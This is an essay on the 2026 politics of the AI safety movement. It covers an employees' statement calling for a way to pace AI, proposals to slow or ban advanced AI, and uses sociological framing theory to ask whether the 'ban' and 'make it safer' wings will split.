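By then, people at the companies had begun to say things that only outsiders had said in 2023. On 28 July, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies published a joint statement asking the US for a way to pace AI. It had 1,134 signatories on the first day (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and later 1,171 (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). They included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, and John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines.

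ABC7 Los Angeles' *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) carried a CNN report that the signatories had urged the government to slow AI down. The statement itself is more cautious, asking the United States to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools needed" to control the pace, because companies close to automating AI research "may need the option to buy time". People who hoped never to use that option could therefore sign the statement alongside people who wanted to use it immediately.

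Amodei went further in September and called for a slowdown, and Altman, Demis Hassabis and Musk agreed. In November he proposed a law that would require outside testing, let the government block dangerous training, and make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He still opposed a general pause. Sacks called the proposed law "regulatory capture" too.

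The September agreement makes it hard to describe the political fight as OpenAI against Anthropic. OpenAI's chief executive, Altman, was endorsing a slower pace while its president, Brockman, was one of the main donors to a network that campaigned against regulation. The two may disagree, or they may see no conflict between wanting companies to slow down together and wanting states not to regulate them.

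Others want much stricter limits on AI than Amodei does. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September to ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced development. Its opponents include libertarians at the magazine *Reason*, who argue that it would criminalise AI that people already use. On the right, Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, fought the plan to override state laws. In October 2025 he signed a call to prohibit superintelligence until the public wants it and scientists broadly agree that it is safe. Paolo Benanti, the priest who later criticised Peter Thiel's lectures in Rome, signed it too.

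Bannon and Sanders are the kind of surprising validators Bristow and colleagues had hoped for. They have little in common with the rationalists who first argued for a halt, and probably little interest in decision theory. Sanders talks about workers and billionaires. Many religious critics object to the ambition of replacing human beings, and would do so even if the machines were perfectly safe. This breadth makes a ban easier to discuss in Congress, but a coalition with so many different reasons could split over what to ban.

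### Ban it or make it safer

The people who most fear AI now disagree about whether to stop the laboratories or help them be careful. Yudkowsky's institute wants an international halt. Many safety researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI think careful companies, outside testing and a slower pace could be enough.

The sociologist Robert Benford studied a similar division among campaigners against nuclear weapons in Austin, Texas, in the 1980s. In sociology, a movement's "frame" is the way it presents a problem, including who is to blame and what people should do. *Framing Processes and Social Movements* (Benford and Snow, 2000) distinguishes "frame disputes", which are about what is true, from "frame resonance disputes", which are about which presentation will win the most support. Frame disputes can concern the diagnosis (what is wrong and whose fault it is) or the prognosis (what would fix it).

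Both wings of the AI movement think AI could kill everyone, but they tend to blame different things. The employees' statement blames "intense competitive pressure" on companies and countries. People who want a ban are more likely to blame the companies themselves. Peace groups had a similar argument over whether the nuclear threat came from the arms industry, runaway technology or the superpowers. The diagnosis matters because it limits which remedies seem reasonable. People who blame the race will want companies and countries to coordinate, while those who think the companies are reckless will want to shut the work down.

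Campaigners disagree about whether to lead with the risk of human extinction. The November ballots suggest they could win more people by talking about electricity bills and jobs. But a town that turns away a data centre does not make AI safer if the company builds it in the next county. Benford found that peace groups that broadened their message in this way quarrelled more internally over purity and territory.

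Benford's work on motives may be the most useful part of his research for AI. Activists who stressed how severe and urgent the nuclear threat was came to feel less able to do anything about it, and they kept going by talking about duty. In *As AI advances, doomers warn the superintelligence apocalypse is nigh*, from The Public's Radio, a reporter asked a man named Liu why he was smiling about the danger. He answered, "because there's nothing we can do about it." Benford would have expected this reaction, though one interview proves nothing about a movement. It also gives campaigners a reason to pair every warning with something a listener can do.

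The theory is less help in predicting whether the wings will separate. Benford concluded that disputes both harmed and helped the Austin movement, which is believable but would fit almost any outcome. Benford and Snow also admit that studies of public contests over framing tend to explain the winner's success by saying its message resonated most, which is circular. *Infighting and Insurrection* (Ghaziani and Kretschmer, 2019) adds that infighting comes before factions form but does not have to end in a split.

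The American campaign against the death penalty is an encouraging precedent. One wing wanted to abolish executions, while another, mostly lawyers, tried to save clients one at a time. The two kept working together because each knew it needed the other. The sociologist Herbert Haines, who described this, had earlier found that donations to moderate civil rights groups rose in the 1960s as radical ones became prominent. Sanders's bill could help Amodei in the same way by making a 90-day wait look modest, though Sacks's reaction suggests that it hasn't had that effect on him.

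Many safety researchers work for and hold shares in the companies that the other wing wants to stop, whereas the lawyers in the death penalty case did not work for the prisons. A ban would eliminate the researchers' jobs, so their preference for safer laboratories could come from their beliefs or from their position, and framing theory offers no way to tell which. Benford and Snow cite a study of the civil rights movement in which one frame prevailed because of who controlled the funding and whom politicians favoured.

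The way a group is organised may also explain why it splits. Kretschmer describes research on Students for a Democratic Society, a large anti-war group of the 1960s, and the Clamshell Alliance, which opposed nuclear power. Both gave ordinary members a lot of say and had no good way to settle disagreements as they grew, and the Clamshell Alliance fell apart. Sutton and Chaves found trouble where leaders tightened control, so too little authority may be as dangerous as too much. The AI safety movement has almost no central authority, but it also has no common membership. Its wings already belong to separate organisations, so they can fall out badly without splitting an organisation.

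So far they have avoided a choice by signing texts that suit both, such as the 2023 sentence and the 2026 statement. Congress may soon make that harder. In November Casar named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the session beginning in January 2027. Every leading laboratory is working towards that kind of AI, and the employees' statement was about this danger. If beliefs about the remedy matter most, the 1,171 signatories should divide over such a bill within each company, with some backing it against their employer's wishes. If money and position matter most, nearly all should end up siding with their employer.
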